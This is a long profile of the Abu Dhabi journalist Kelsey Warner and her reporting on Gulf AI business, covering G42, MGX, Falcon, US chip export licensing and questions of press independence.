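# Kelsey Warner: technology and AI reporting from Abu Dhabi, at The National and Semafor Gulf

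## Who Kelsey Warner is, and the companies and rules on the beat

Kelsey Warner is a journalist in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), who reports on business, technology and state investment in the Gulf. Warner covered the region's companies for Forbes Middle East and then technology for The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi. Warner then became UAE editor of The Circuit, a news site about business in the Middle East, and in September 2024 joined the American news company Semafor as a reporter for the launch of its Gulf edition.

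Warner covers the business and diplomacy of artificial intelligence (AI), including who builds data centres, who pays for them, and whether the United States will allow the sale of the chips they use. The same few Abu Dhabi companies recur in this coverage, and readers new to the Gulf need some idea of what they are and who runs them to follow it.

### Training and early work

The Circuit's short staff profile, *Kelsey Warner*, is the fullest account of Warner's early career. Warner graduated from the University of Massachusetts Boston and earned a master's degree from the Columbia University School of Journalism. Before becoming a journalist, Warner worked for a Boston nonprofit that gave emergency money to families facing homelessness. Warner has also written for The Christian Science Monitor and The New York Times, though the profile doesn't list the titles or subjects of those articles.

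At Forbes Middle East, the regional edition of the American business magazine, Warner covered the region's first unicorns, start-ups valued at $1 billion or more. Careem, a ride-hailing company, became the first in the Middle East in 2016. Uber bought it three years later for $3.1 billion, according to The National's *Careem CEO on a decade of growth and 'decacorn' ambitions* (2022), a podcast episode that Warner co-hosted. Warner also covered the billionaire Arab families who head conglomerates, groups that own companies in many unrelated industries. Covering the families was probably better preparation than covering start-ups for reporting on AI in Abu Dhabi, where one sheikh chairs both the leading AI company and the main AI investment fund.

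The profile gives no dates for the degrees, the nonprofit job, the American articles or the time at Forbes Middle East, but other records narrow the range a little. Warner was writing for The National by 1 December 2018, the date of two articles on the newspaper's author page *Kelsey Warner*, one about a data breach at the hotel group Marriott and the other about the economic gains from employing more women. If Careem became the first unicorn in 2016, Warner most likely covered unicorns for Forbes between that year and late 2018. The Circuit's profile mentions nearly a decade of living and working in Abu Dhabi, and Warner had left The Circuit by September 2024, so the move to the Gulf probably came in the mid-2010s. These records don't show when Warner was at university.

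### Why the UAE spends oil money on AI

The Gulf governments do not expect oil to keep their countries rich indefinitely. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, an introduction for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Soliman (2026) argues that the income and influence they get from oil have already begun to shrink. In Soliman's account, they are using today's oil revenue to invest in whatever industry comes next, and AI is both a hedge against oil's decline and a possible replacement for it.

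The motive is also political. Soliman describes "compute", the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, as a source of power between states, much as oil has been. Every modern state needs electricity, but having it gives no state an edge over the others. Compute is scarcer and varies in quality. Training the best AI models takes the most advanced chips, very large data centres and a steady supply of energy, which only a handful of firms and countries can bring together. A government that could offer its partners both cheap oil and cheap computing would have influence with them.

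The UAE has capital and energy, and its location between Europe, Asia and Africa shortens the delay when data travels to users on those continents. It does not make the chips, and much of Warner's later reporting stems from that.

Soliman calls the spending a gamble, since it pays off only if AI delivers much of what its developers promise. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, recalls that financial analysts sharply criticised Gulf funds almost a decade ago for putting money into speculative Silicon Valley ventures instead of traditional investments.

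The UAE government appointed a minister for AI in 2017, the first in the world according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Boston Consulting Group, in an assessment that Soliman cites, compared the six Gulf monarchies on more than 30 indicators of readiness for AI. It put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the second-highest of four classes and the other four countries one class lower. Saudi Arabia, the UAE's main rival in the region, set up its own state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, in May 2025.

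Two public institutions in Abu Dhabi supply research and people. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which opened in 2019, trains computer scientists and does research so that the country depends less on foreign experts. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research centre that develops technology itself. Its best-known product is Falcon, a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. TII made Falcon open source, according to a headline on The National's *Kelsey Warner* page, so outsiders can download the model and build on it. Two more versions, Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1, followed in 2025. Falcon is the UAE's own work, while much of the money in Warner's AI stories goes into American models and chips.

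### Who controls the Abu Dhabi companies

Mubadala, the oldest of the main investors on the beat, is a sovereign wealth fund, which means it invests a government's money, in this case Abu Dhabi's. It has been interested in computing hardware since the 2000s, when it made a large investment in GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer. Soliman treats that investment as typical of an older relationship, in which Americans saw the Gulf mainly as a source of capital. Gulf governments now want the technology on their own soil as well.

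G42, a conglomerate founded in 2018, is at the centre of that effort. It provides AI and cloud computing (computing power used over the internet) to clients in fields from healthcare to government. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. The UAE government and private partners including Microsoft back G42, according to MENA Tech's *UAE Company Allocates $25 Billion to Expand Artificial Intelligence Investments*. The embassy puts Microsoft's commitment, announced in April 2024, at $1.5 billion. G42 is the majority shareholder of Khazna, which owns and runs data centres in the UAE.

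MGX is the group's investment arm and its youngest member. Abu Dhabi's leaders conceived it in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42 launched it in 2024 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executive of Mubadala, is vice chairman. Soliman calls MGX a $100 billion firm, but in February 2026 Bloomberg described that figure as a target for assets under management that MGX was still racing to reach.

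In July 2026 MGX announced that its first fund had raised $49 billion from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, against a target of $45 billion, and had invested in 14 companies. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) also reports that MGX has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, and joined a group of investors in a deal worth about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centres. Outside AI, it lists MGX's $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and its stake in the venture that kept TikTok running in the United States. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX secures $50B for AI investments* adds xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to the holdings, and treats the presence of so many foreign partners as a sign of Abu Dhabi's credibility as an investor, in contrast to the criticism that Hancock recalls.

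The companies are formally separate but closely linked. Mubadala invests the state's money and helped to found MGX, which buys shares in the American firms that develop AI. G42 and Khazna build and run the data centres that such firms need. One official chairs both G42 and MGX and also advises the president on security. American officials considering any chip sale to G42 therefore have to think about relations with the Emirati state as well as the customer.

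The network reaches well beyond data centres. In June 2026, Semafor's author page *Kelsey Warner* listed an article about AIQ, an AI firm for the energy industry that G42 created with the state oil company ADNOC, and another about M42, a healthcare firm backed by Mubadala that has built a large database of the population's genes. Warner's employer, Semafor Gulf, also had four launch partners: G42, Mubadala, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Invest Qatar (Pattni, 2024, *Semafor Gulf launches today with inaugural editorial team*). Pattni, Semafor's head of communications, described these as partnerships on digital projects and events. They are not evidence that the partners influenced any article, but readers of Warner's coverage of G42 should know about them.

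### Why chips need a licence

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first made these chips to handle images, but they also suit the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run AI models. The US government controls exports of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs because they are "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. For example, the same cluster of GPUs can run a chatbot for a bank or sort through intelligence data for an army.

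Sellers of goods under these controls may need an export licence, the US government's permission to send the goods to a buyer abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system, and the rules depend heavily on the destination. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

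The extension had more to do with China than with what the Gulf states might do with the chips themselves. A buyer in a third country can resell chips to a Chinese company, or keep them and rent out the computing power to a customer in China. Counting the chips would reveal a resale but not a rental, so American officials have wanted to know who uses a data centre as well as who owns it.

They had particular reasons to ask this about the Gulf. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were among the first countries in the region to build 5G mobile networks, using Chinese technology. Soliman notes that this raised questions in the United States and put the Gulf governments in a difficult position between Washington and Beijing, although the same networks later provided the fast connections that AI services need. Rasanah, a research institute in Saudi Arabia, points out in *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*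 that Gulf governments still attract partners from both sides. It regards chip controls as part of a turn towards technological protectionism, which is roughly how they look to a country that can afford the chips but isn't allowed to buy them.

One argument against strict rules is that Chinese companies may take the Gulf market if American companies are not allowed to sell there. The American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* presents US policy as a balance between the risk that sales will pass technology and data to China and the risk that restrictions will leave the region's AI to China. Dent and Rumley, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, also warn that an overprotective policy could drive Gulf states to buy from America's adversaries.

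How seriously to take that warning depends on whether the UAE would really go elsewhere. Soliman thinks the Gulf states could advance with Beijing's help, though by a longer and more complicated route. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, rules out turning to China: "We are not hedging." His promise helps the UAE's case less than it seems to, because if the country would never turn to China, the United States could refuse to sell it chips and lose some sales and goodwill, but not lose the region to Beijing. If the UAE might turn to China, the commercial argument for selling gets stronger, but so does the worry about where the chips will end up.

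Besides China, another obstacle is the "America First" policy on AI that some American officials favour. Analysts at AGSI, the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, say that both American parties are concerned about Chinese influence in the Gulf, but that officials who favour this policy have little reason to help any other country make rapid gains with the best American technology.

Abu Dhabi has responded by offering guarantees. The Microsoft deal of 2024 came with an agreement, worked out in consultation with both governments, that sets binding standards for G42 on cybersecurity, data protection and compliance with export controls. G42 is also testing a system that uses cryptography to track the work on its chips, so that American officials can check in real time who is using them. This addresses the problem of rented computing, which counting the hardware would not. But G42 is itself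 building the system that others will use to judge it, and the description comes from the UAE's embassy, which has an interest in presenting it favourably. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state whom the embassy quotes in support of the scheme, calls it voluntary.

The United States has since loosened the rule. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into A:5, a group of trusted countries in its export regulations, citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner. The UAE government and approved companies can now receive more kinds of controlled goods without a licence, including advanced chips. The exemption covers only certain items and buyers, so a company without approval must still apply for a licence.

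## From start-ups to AI at The National and The Circuit, 2019 to 2024

Kelsey Warner's first months at The National had little to do with AI. The paper's archive for the winter of 2018 to 2019 includes Warner's reports on bank profits, the US government shutdown and an airline that mistakenly sold first-class tickets at economy prices twice in one month. One exception, in February 2019, was a profile of Seez, a Dubai company that used AI to negotiate car prices. It appeared in "Generation start-up", a series about founders that Warner regularly wrote for.

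By the summer of 2019 Warner was mostly covering technology companies and their deals. In June the UAE's economy minister approved Uber's purchase of Careem, and in July WeWork, the office-sharing company, chose its first UAE location, at Hub71, Abu Dhabi's government-backed start-up centre. The National's archive lists five articles by Warner dated 14 October, on Tesla's batteries, Instagram's filters, driverless delivery vans, a firm that detects counterfeit luxury goods, and Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency. Warner had also written about Libra in July, when the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, called it "a dangerous liability". In October the group urged the project's 27 partners to withdraw.

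### The Future section, the podcast and the newsletter

At a conference in Abu Dhabi in May 2018, The National announced that it would hire a "future editor", which it described as a first for the region. Warner was still assistant business editor on 4 September 2019, according to the notes to The National's podcast episode *Millennial disappointments, Saudi growth strategy and Musk vs. Ma* (2019). By 29 October, Warner was future editor and was reporting from an investment conference in Riyadh, according to the notes to The National's *Tech, finance, energy and the future at Saudi FII* (2019).

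According to The Circuit's profile, Warner was the founding editor of The National's Future section. Warner seems to have started the job before the section had that label. In 2019 and 2020 Warner's articles appeared under headings such as Technology, Science and Government, and by December 2021 The National was filing some of them under "Future". In November 2019 alone, Warner wrote about a UAE plan to regulate asteroid mining, a walking moon rover and the use of mushrooms to support life on Mars. AI was one of many new technologies Warner covered, and Warner usually approached it like the others, by asking what it might do for the UAE's economy.

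Both podcast episodes belong to Business Extra, The National's weekly business programme. Mustafa Alrawi, a senior editor, hosted it in 2019, and Warner was a frequent guest. By February 2021 Warner was co-host, and the two discussed an arms fair that month in The National's *Abu Dhabi's IDEX demonstrates the future of defence is here* (2021). By May 2023 Warner was presenting episodes without Alrawi, including The National's *Cyber risks in the AI age* (2023), an interview with a security executive at Palo Alto Networks. Other guests that spring ran the regional businesses of LinkedIn, Snap and Pfizer. Most guests were executives talking about their own industries, but in October 2020 Warner invited Jennifer Zhu Scott, a critic of big technology companies, to discuss whether Google and Facebook should pay people for their data.

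Warner also wrote a weekly newsletter about the beat, which the Circuit profile does not name. It may have been Future Beat, The National's technology newsletter, but Reletter's directory entry, *Future Beat*, lists the newspaper itself as the author. The dates of Warner's newsletter cannot be confirmed either.

### The first AI stories

On 16 October 2019 Abu Dhabi launched MBZUAI, its AI university, with classes due to start the following September. More than a hundred graduate programmes in AI already existed, mainly in North America, China and Britain. Warner reported in *World's first artificial intelligence university to open in Abu Dhabi* that, to compete with them, MBZUAI offered every student a full scholarship, a monthly stipend, health insurance and housing. Sultan Al Jaber, the minister who chaired its trustees, compared AI with electricity and the railways.

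Warner compared the consultancy PwC's forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 with the money raised by AI start-ups in the Middle East and North Africa. Magnitt, a company that collects data on start-ups, counted 128 in the region that used AI. Together they had raised $18 million, an average of about $140,000 each. Warner took this as a sign that the industry was at an early stage, and noted that half the money had arrived that year. Faisal Hamady of Boston Consulting Group said of the more than 20 countries with national AI strategies: "It's a bit of a positioning game."

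Elsewhere in the article, Warner was less cautious, predicting that with the university open, AI research "will be both common and local in the UAE", although the university had no students yet.

The trustees included Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42; the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee; and professors from Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2019, three years before the US restricted chip sales to China, Abu Dhabi could recruit American and Chinese experts to the same board without much comment.

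A month later Warner interviewed Faisal Al Bannai, the head of Edge, a defence group that Abu Dhabi had just formed from 25 state-owned companies with about 12,000 employees. Drones had struck Saudi oil plants that September and briefly halted more than half of the country's production. In *Abu Dhabi defence group Edge looks to smart technology*, Warner reported Al Bannai's view that armies needed better intelligence and more accurate weapons to deal with such attacks, because militant groups could quickly assemble drones from parts on general sale and then hide among civilians. Edge was looking at defence systems that use AI and "investing heavily" in autonomous vehicles of all kinds.

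A state company was describing weapons that might one day select or track targets with little human help, but the article does not discuss the obvious question of who would be responsible for their mistakes. It includes the claim that greater accuracy will reduce casualties in war, in a sentence that probably paraphrases Al Bannai but could be read as Warner's own judgment.

Also in November 2019, ADNOC and G42 agreed to set up AIQ, a joint venture in AI for the oil and gas industry. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ADNOC and Abu Dhabi-Based Group 42 launch AI joint venture* (2020) puts ADNOC's stake at 60% and G42's at 40%. AIQ had already started work on its first products when Warner covered the launch in October 2020, in The National's *Adnoc and Group 42 form joint venture to develop AI products*. That article is the earliest of these stories to centre on G42, and Warner returned to AIQ in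 2026.

The same few people kept turning up. Al Jaber chaired the university's trustees and also ran ADNOC. Al Bannai moved to the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body above TII, and was there when Warner reported in March 2021 that Abu Dhabi had begun to build a quantum computer. In April 2021 she profiled Najwa Aaraj, a cryptographer who worked on protecting data in finance, defence and healthcare. Aaraj is now chief executive of TII, according to Computer Weekly.

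### Three stories from May and June 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a main news subject everywhere, and Abu Dhabi soon had its own model to promote. TII announced Falcon on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI introduced GPT-4. Warner (2023) reported on Falcon in *'Cheaper and faster' ChatGPT rival being built in Abu Dhabi*. The headline referred to the cost of running Falcon compared with GPT-3, OpenAI's older model, and with models from Google and DeepMind. The comparison relied on a Stanford University evaluation that had not yet been published, and results on Falcon's accuracy, bias and reasoning were also still to come.

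#### Oversight as strict as for uranium

At a conference organised by The National in May, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, called for a global coalition to regulate the technology. He argued that if a country begins to enrich uranium to weapons grade, detection systems let the rest of the world find out, whether or not that country admits it. "We need to have the same level of rigour," he said of AI, The National reported on 19 May.

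He argued that a global body was needed because national rules cannot protect a small country. The UAE could have the best safeguards in the world and its people would still suffer if AI went wrong in China, the United States or Britain, since the same networks connect them all. He also thought governments should not wait for the heads of AI companies to work out a plan with lawmakers. As background, Warner cited a US Senate hearing three days earlier at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called regulation "critical". The article wrongly describes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as chief executive of Microsoft. Competition Policy International's *UAE Official* summarised the story for competition lawyers.

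Software is much easier to copy and hide than an enrichment plant, a weakness in the comparison that nobody in the article points out. Inspectors can look for enrichment because it takes large, specialised plants and a material that governments already track. The closest equivalent in AI is a data centre full of advanced chips, which outsiders can at least count. Al Olama did not say whether he had data centres in mind, but American officials later wanted that kind of scrutiny of the UAE's own.

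#### The open release of Falcon

Six days after that story, TII made the 40-billion-parameter version of Falcon available for anyone to download. Parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training that a model uses to produce text. TII trained Falcon on about one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A programmer who downloads the weights can run the model on other computers and change its behaviour, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

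The industry therefore disagreed about such releases. Warner (2023) reported in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* that Google and OpenAI kept their main models closed and expressed concern that people could use them to spread misinformation or other dangerous content. Supporters of open models replied that secrecy holds back innovation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had also released a model, had told The New York Times that the open platform would win. Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed AI research at TII, said openness would make the technology more transparent and accountable.

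TII also had commercial reasons for making Falcon free. The model had arrived late in a market that American companies led, and free access was a quick way to attract developers. The institute asked researchers and companies to propose uses for Falcon, and VentureOne, the government's commercial arm for such research, offered free computing power for the best proposals. For a young company, the computing power could be worth more than the model, because training is expensive.

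The model's original licence required royalties from businesses that earned more than a certain amount from it, according to *Falcon*, an article on the website of the Italian technology company noze. TII dropped that condition in June and switched to a standard open licence. When Warner described a decision "to freely give away" the technology, businesses above that threshold still had to pay royalties.

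Warner did not connect the release with Al Olama's speech, although the two were in tension. Within a week, a minister had asked for AI controls modelled on those for nuclear material, and a government institute had published a model whose later use no one could monitor. One possible defence is that Falcon was much smaller than the most advanced systems, and Al Olama may have been thinking of those. The National did not raise the question, so neither the minister nor TII had to make that argument there.

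TII kept the policy. In September 2023 it released a version with 180 billion parameters, then the largest open model available, and it has published new ones since.

#### Sam Altman at Hub71

Altman visited Abu Dhabi on 6 June 2023 during a world tour and spent an hour taking audience questions at Hub71. Warner noted in *Sam Altman* that this was unusual, since Altman normally gave interviews or testified to lawmakers. He flattered his hosts by saying that the UAE had been discussing AI "since before it was cool", a remark that went into the headline.

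Altman had recently suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. He now denied having made a threat and said that regulation in Europe was good. He also proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the safe use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Warner linked this proposal to Al Olama's speech the month before, and the minister and the company did agree on it.

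A week earlier, Altman had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Warner quoted it and wrote that Altman "tempered those views" in Abu Dhabi, where he described AI systems as "tools and not creatures". He added that people could stay involved at every stage of AI's development and that removing them would be a mistake.

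"Tempered" is Warner's interpretation, and it's open to doubt. The statement Altman signed compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A nuclear weapon is a tool, so someone can believe that AI is only a tool and also that it might kill everyone. In Abu Dhabi, Altman mainly changed his emphasis. He told a room of founders and officials that people would look back on 2023 as a time when lives were not very good compared with what had since become possible.

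The UAE still supports international rules in 2026. In July, The National reported that Al Olama, speaking at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, called for an independent judiciary to help institutions like the UN shape AI, but also urged optimism and wider access to the technology.

### Ownership and independence

The National belongs to International Media Investments, an Abu Dhabi company owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE. He is a brother of the country's president and of Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42. When Warner covered G42 or a government institute, she was writing about a company or a government led by the family of her newspaper's owner.

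The press freedom groups Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House both rate the UAE poorly, citing laws that punish criticism of the authorities and the self-censorship that results. The National has one outside check through its membership of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which handles complaints against British newspapers and some others. IPSO can rule on errors in published articles but can do little about questions reporters didn't ask.

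Mina Al-Oraibi, the paper's editor-in-chief, set out a similar standard in a discussion of fake news at The National's 2018 conference. Al-Oraibi said trusted outlets show that they are accurate, check their facts and admit their mistakes. This is a fair test of what a newspaper prints, but the worry about state influence is largely about what it leaves out. Looking at whom Warner quoted helps to assess that.

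| Article | People quoted | Objections in the article |
|---|---|---|
| AI university, October 2019 | A minister, the interim president, a consultant, a data manager | None |
| Edge, November 2019 | Edge's chief executive | None |
| Falcon announced, March 2023 | Two TII officials; OpenAI's chief scientist, from another publication | None |
| Call for AI oversight, May 2023 | The AI minister; Altman, from his Senate evidence | None to the minister's plan |
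| Falcon released, May 2023 | Two Abu Dhabi officials; Meta's chief AI scientist, from another publication | Misuse of open models, a concern of Google and OpenAI |
| Altman at Hub71, June 2023 | Altman, a Hub71 manager, the AI university's president | The extinction statement, which Altman had signed |

None of the six includes an independent critic of a UAE institution. The two objections they contain are about AI in general, and both come from people who build it. In her articles on Libra, by contrast, Warner twice reported an outside group's attack on Facebook.

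This fits the pattern that press-freedom groups describe, but it is weak evidence that anyone interfered. Five of the six articles are short reports of an announcement or a speech, and such reports often quote only the people involved, in any country. The Libra stories existed because a critic had published something. A critic of Edge or TII inside the UAE would have had good reason to keep quiet, so Warner may have had nobody local to call. But experts abroad could have spoken more freely, and the Edge article is the hardest to excuse because it was a longer interview about AI in weapons and quoted only Al Bannai.

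The articles are still useful as a record of what officials said and when, but much less useful for judging whether the officials were right.

### At The Circuit

Warner was UAE editor of The Circuit between working at The National and Semafor. Warner's last regular articles for The National date from 21 June 2023, when the newspaper published *What start-ups need to know about coming to the UAE* (2023) and a report on a TII laboratory that prints rocket parts. By 27 November, The National's *Business Extra* (2023) had a new host, Cody Combs, also the paper's new future editor. Warner left the newspaper at some point between those dates. The job at The Circuit had ended by 12 September 2024, when MediaSource's *Semafor strengthens Gulf reporting team* (2024) announced Warner's appointment at Semafor and described Warner as The Circuit's former UAE editor. Warner therefore spent at most a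 little under 15 months at The Circuit.

Jewish Insider, an American news site about politics and Jewish affairs, launched The Circuit in January 2022 to cover the Middle East through business and culture. The UAE and Israel had established diplomatic relations in 2020 under the Abraham Accords, and Jewish Insider's *Daily Kickoff* (2022) said the new site was for "doers and deal-makers" in the United States, the Gulf and Israel who were getting to know one another. Warner wrote about Abu Dhabi for its audience of foreign investors and executives. Sheikh Mansour did not own The Circuit, but its business depended on the ties that the accords had created, so it was not a neutral observer of the region either.

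The Circuit followed AI closely, although it's uncertain which of the stories Warner wrote. Its *G42 partners with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT tools to the Middle East* appeared four months after Altman's visit and repeats his "before it was cool" remark. Under the agreement, G42 would build products on OpenAI's models for banks, energy companies and healthcare providers, and supply data centre capacity so that the models could serve users in the region. The article mentions G42's work with Cerebras, an American company whose AI supercomputers offered an alternative to Nvidia's chips, and its joint venture with Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms manufacturer. It also describes PwC's forecast for the UAE economy as one "that the government often cites", a small warning that was missing from Warner's 2019 article on the university.

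The sums had grown quickly by March 2024, when MGX launched. That week, The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's new AI investment firm MGX in talks with Altman* (2024) reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for a chip-making business. In May, The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi rolls out big updates to two flagship AI products* (2024) covered an update to Falcon and a mobile app for JAIS, an Arabic and English chatbot. Abu Dhabi was still developing its own models, but the larger deals were now for the chips and buildings needed to run other developers' models.

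## Chips and data centres at Semafor Gulf, 2024 and 2025

Semafor launched its Gulf edition on 16 September 2024 with an editor, two reporters and a newsletter sent three times a week. Mohammed Sergie, the editor, had worked for Dow Jones and Bloomberg. Sarah Dadouch, previously of The Washington Post, focused on Saudi Arabia, and Warner worked from Abu Dhabi. Justin Smith, Semafor's chief executive, thought the big news organisations usually wrote for readers in their home countries. In Arab News' *Semafor Gulf launches with lineup of expert contributors* (2024), he promised to "actually report for the region and the world interested in the region".

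AI was only part of Warner's job. In September 2025, Warner's author page at Semafor listed 18 articles, only one of which was about AI chips and data centres. The others included articles on a $200 million deal to bring the Metropolitan Opera to Riyadh and an early Christian relic on an Abu Dhabi island.

Semafor divides its longer articles into sections with fixed headings. "The Scoop" or "The News" gives the new facts, and "Know More" gives background. A section headed with the reporter's name, such as "Kelsey's view", gives the reporter's analysis, and "Room for Disagreement" sets out an opposing argument. The National's articles had no such labels, so readers sometimes had to guess whether a judgment was Warner's or an interviewee's.

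### The scoop about G42's licence

Warner's first major story for Semafor, *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024), came out three days before Semafor Gulf launched. Warner and Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, revealed that the United States had approved the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year. The order included a "sizable" number of H100s, then among the most sought-after chips for AI, though the article gives no figure.

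One unnamed person "with knowledge of the matter" was the source for the news of the approval. Several other unnamed people described G42's security, and G42 and Nvidia declined to comment. The story grew out of a trip on which Albergotti spent a couple of days meeting people in the technology industry in Abu Dhabi and Dubai (Albergotti, 2024). Albergotti and Warner wrote that the security measures helped persuade American officials, but they quoted no American official on the decision.

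Many of the measures were meant to keep Chinese spies out. G42 used only Western hardware in its new data centres and removed every part with ties to China from the older ones, including unplugged parts. It separated the servers from equipment such as security cameras and cooling systems, which made it harder for a hacker to reach the servers through a camera. It screened customers, workers and visitors, and did not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. It also hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its defences and look for gaps.

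G42 monitored its data centres in real time to catch customers who rented computing power for a forbidden purpose. It looked for changes in computing use that might mean a customer was building a model large enough to raise security concerns. This protection depends on G42 noticing such changes and acting on them.

The article connects the security work with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, after which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Cloud Act, an American law of 2018, requires American cloud companies to give US criminal investigators customers' data under subpoena, even if the data is stored abroad. The UAE was building a national DNA database and did not want a foreign government to have that power. Copying Microsoft's cloud service would have cost too much, so G42 wrote software that worked with Microsoft's encryption technology. Microsoft would still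 have to obey a subpoena, but the data it handed over would be encrypted. Microsoft became interested in 2022 because the software could help it sell cloud services to other governments with the same worry.

G42 was therefore promising customers that their data would be hidden from American courts, and promising American officials that it would catch customers who misused its chips. It can keep both promises because it can measure how much computing customers use without reading their data. But this measurement shows only that a customer is running something large, and officials would still have to find out what it was.

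The article's analysis is headed "Reed's view", so it is Albergotti's, not Warner's. Albergotti argued that American and Emirati interests were "fairly aligned", and that G42 would take American technology into developing countries where Chinese companies might otherwise win the business. Albergotti also suggested that data centres in the United States might be at greater risk from Chinese hackers than those in the UAE, but cited only the amount of work G42 had done as evidence.

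G42's Chinese investments are a stronger objection than the one in "Room for Disagreement", which was that China was the UAE's largest trading partner outside oil, with $81 billion of trade in 2023. Imports of cars and trainers reveal little about what happens to chips. Albergotti and Warner reported that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese firms in November 2023, but didn't say who took them over. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, control passed to a new investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chaired G42.

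The report of the approval itself has held up. A year later, a G42 spokesperson came close to officially confirming it, saying in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) that the company had designed its security "to meet and exceed license conditions".

### Khazna's plans in the United States

In May 2025 Warner interviewed Hassan Alnaqbi, chief executive of Khazna, at the company's Dubai headquarters. Khazna already planned data centres in Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and parts of Europe. Alnaqbi was also considering the United States, where the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. He said of the US market, "We can't compete without a presence" (Semafor, *UAE's biggest data center firm eyes US expansion*, 2025).

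Under "Kelsey's view", Warner argued that the UAE had not let American restrictions hold back its AI plans, and that money, software and hardware were increasingly moving in both directions between the two countries. As evidence, Warner reported that G42 had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, thanks to its relationship with the California chipmaker Cerebras. G42 was an investor in Cerebras and its top customer.

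The figure supports the argument, but it also shows how much the restrictions mattered. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, so G42 could expand there while it waited for permission to expand at home. Warner gave no source for the figure and no amounts in megawatts or chips, so it's possible that the ratio was high mainly because G42 had little capacity in the UAE.

The opposing argument was that Khazna might be expanding at a bad time. Microsoft had said in April that it was "slowing or pausing" some construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio, and cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek had raised doubts about how many data centres AI would need. These doubts about demand don't affect Warner's main point, that the UAE depended on Washington and was adapting to that.

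This article also shows the limits of Semafor's labels. Most of "Kelsey's view" is reporting, including a summary of a Reuters story about plans to replace the Biden administration's chip rules, and some of the opinion is in the background section. There, Warner described Alnaqbi, a farmer's son, as "living proof of the UAE's quantum leap in a single generation" and suggested that Khazna's experience of extreme heat could give it an advantage over competitors. Semafor's newsletter of the same day, *UAE largest data center company Khazna considers US expansion* (2025), includes part of the labelled analysis under Warner's byline with no label.

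### Tenants and chips for the Abu Dhabi campus

Two weeks after the Khazna story, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced the UAE–US AI Campus. At five gigawatts, it would be the largest AI infrastructure project outside the United States. OpenAI, MGX, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank were behind the first project on the site, Stargate UAE, which accounted for one gigawatt, while the other four gigawatts still needed customers.

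In early September 2025 Warner reported in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) that G42 was talking to Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI about renting computing capacity from it. None had signed, but Google and Microsoft were the furthest along. G42 also wanted some of the chips to come from AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, all American companies, so that it would not depend entirely on Nvidia.

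Foreign governments were another possible group of customers. G42 was planning "digital embassies", in which a country would keep its data in the UAE to protect it from natural disasters and cyber crime, or because land and energy cost more at home. Those governments would have to trust the UAE with their data, although the UAE had spent years trying to keep its own data out of reach of foreign courts.

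All of this came from one person with direct knowledge of the talks, and Warner did not explain why that person wanted to speak. The story would have been useful to G42 whoever provided it, because a landlord benefits when possible tenants hear that their competitors are interested, and a buyer of Nvidia chips benefits when Nvidia hears about other suppliers. The source may not have intended to help G42.

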